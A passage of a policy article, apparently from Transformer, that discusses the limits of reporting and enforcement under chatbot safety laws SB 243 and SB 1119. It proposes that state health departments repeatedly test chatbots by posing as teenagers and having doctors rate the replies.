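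The reports that companies will file under SB 243 may be of limited use. The law forbids a company to include anything beyond its count of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols, so the reports won't show how many users each company has. Fifty thousand referrals would be one for every 20 users at a company with a million users, but one for every 2,000 at a company with 100 million. The reports also won't show how many people in crisis the system missed.

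Many regulators may lack the staff to investigate companies themselves. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Transformer that state attorneys general often have to ask for money to enforce a law. This matters most where only the attorney general can sue. SB 1119 helps by letting certain local prosecutors and injured children sue as well, and by giving the penalties to the offices that enforce it. But the attorney general will normally see only the company's own summary of an audit, and must give a reason to get the full report.

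A regulator could learn a lot without an audit. Brewster and colleagues needed only one researcher to pose as a teenager and two doctors to rate the chatbots' replies. A state health department could afford to repeat their test every few months, with new questions and longer conversations, and publish the results, naming each chatbot.
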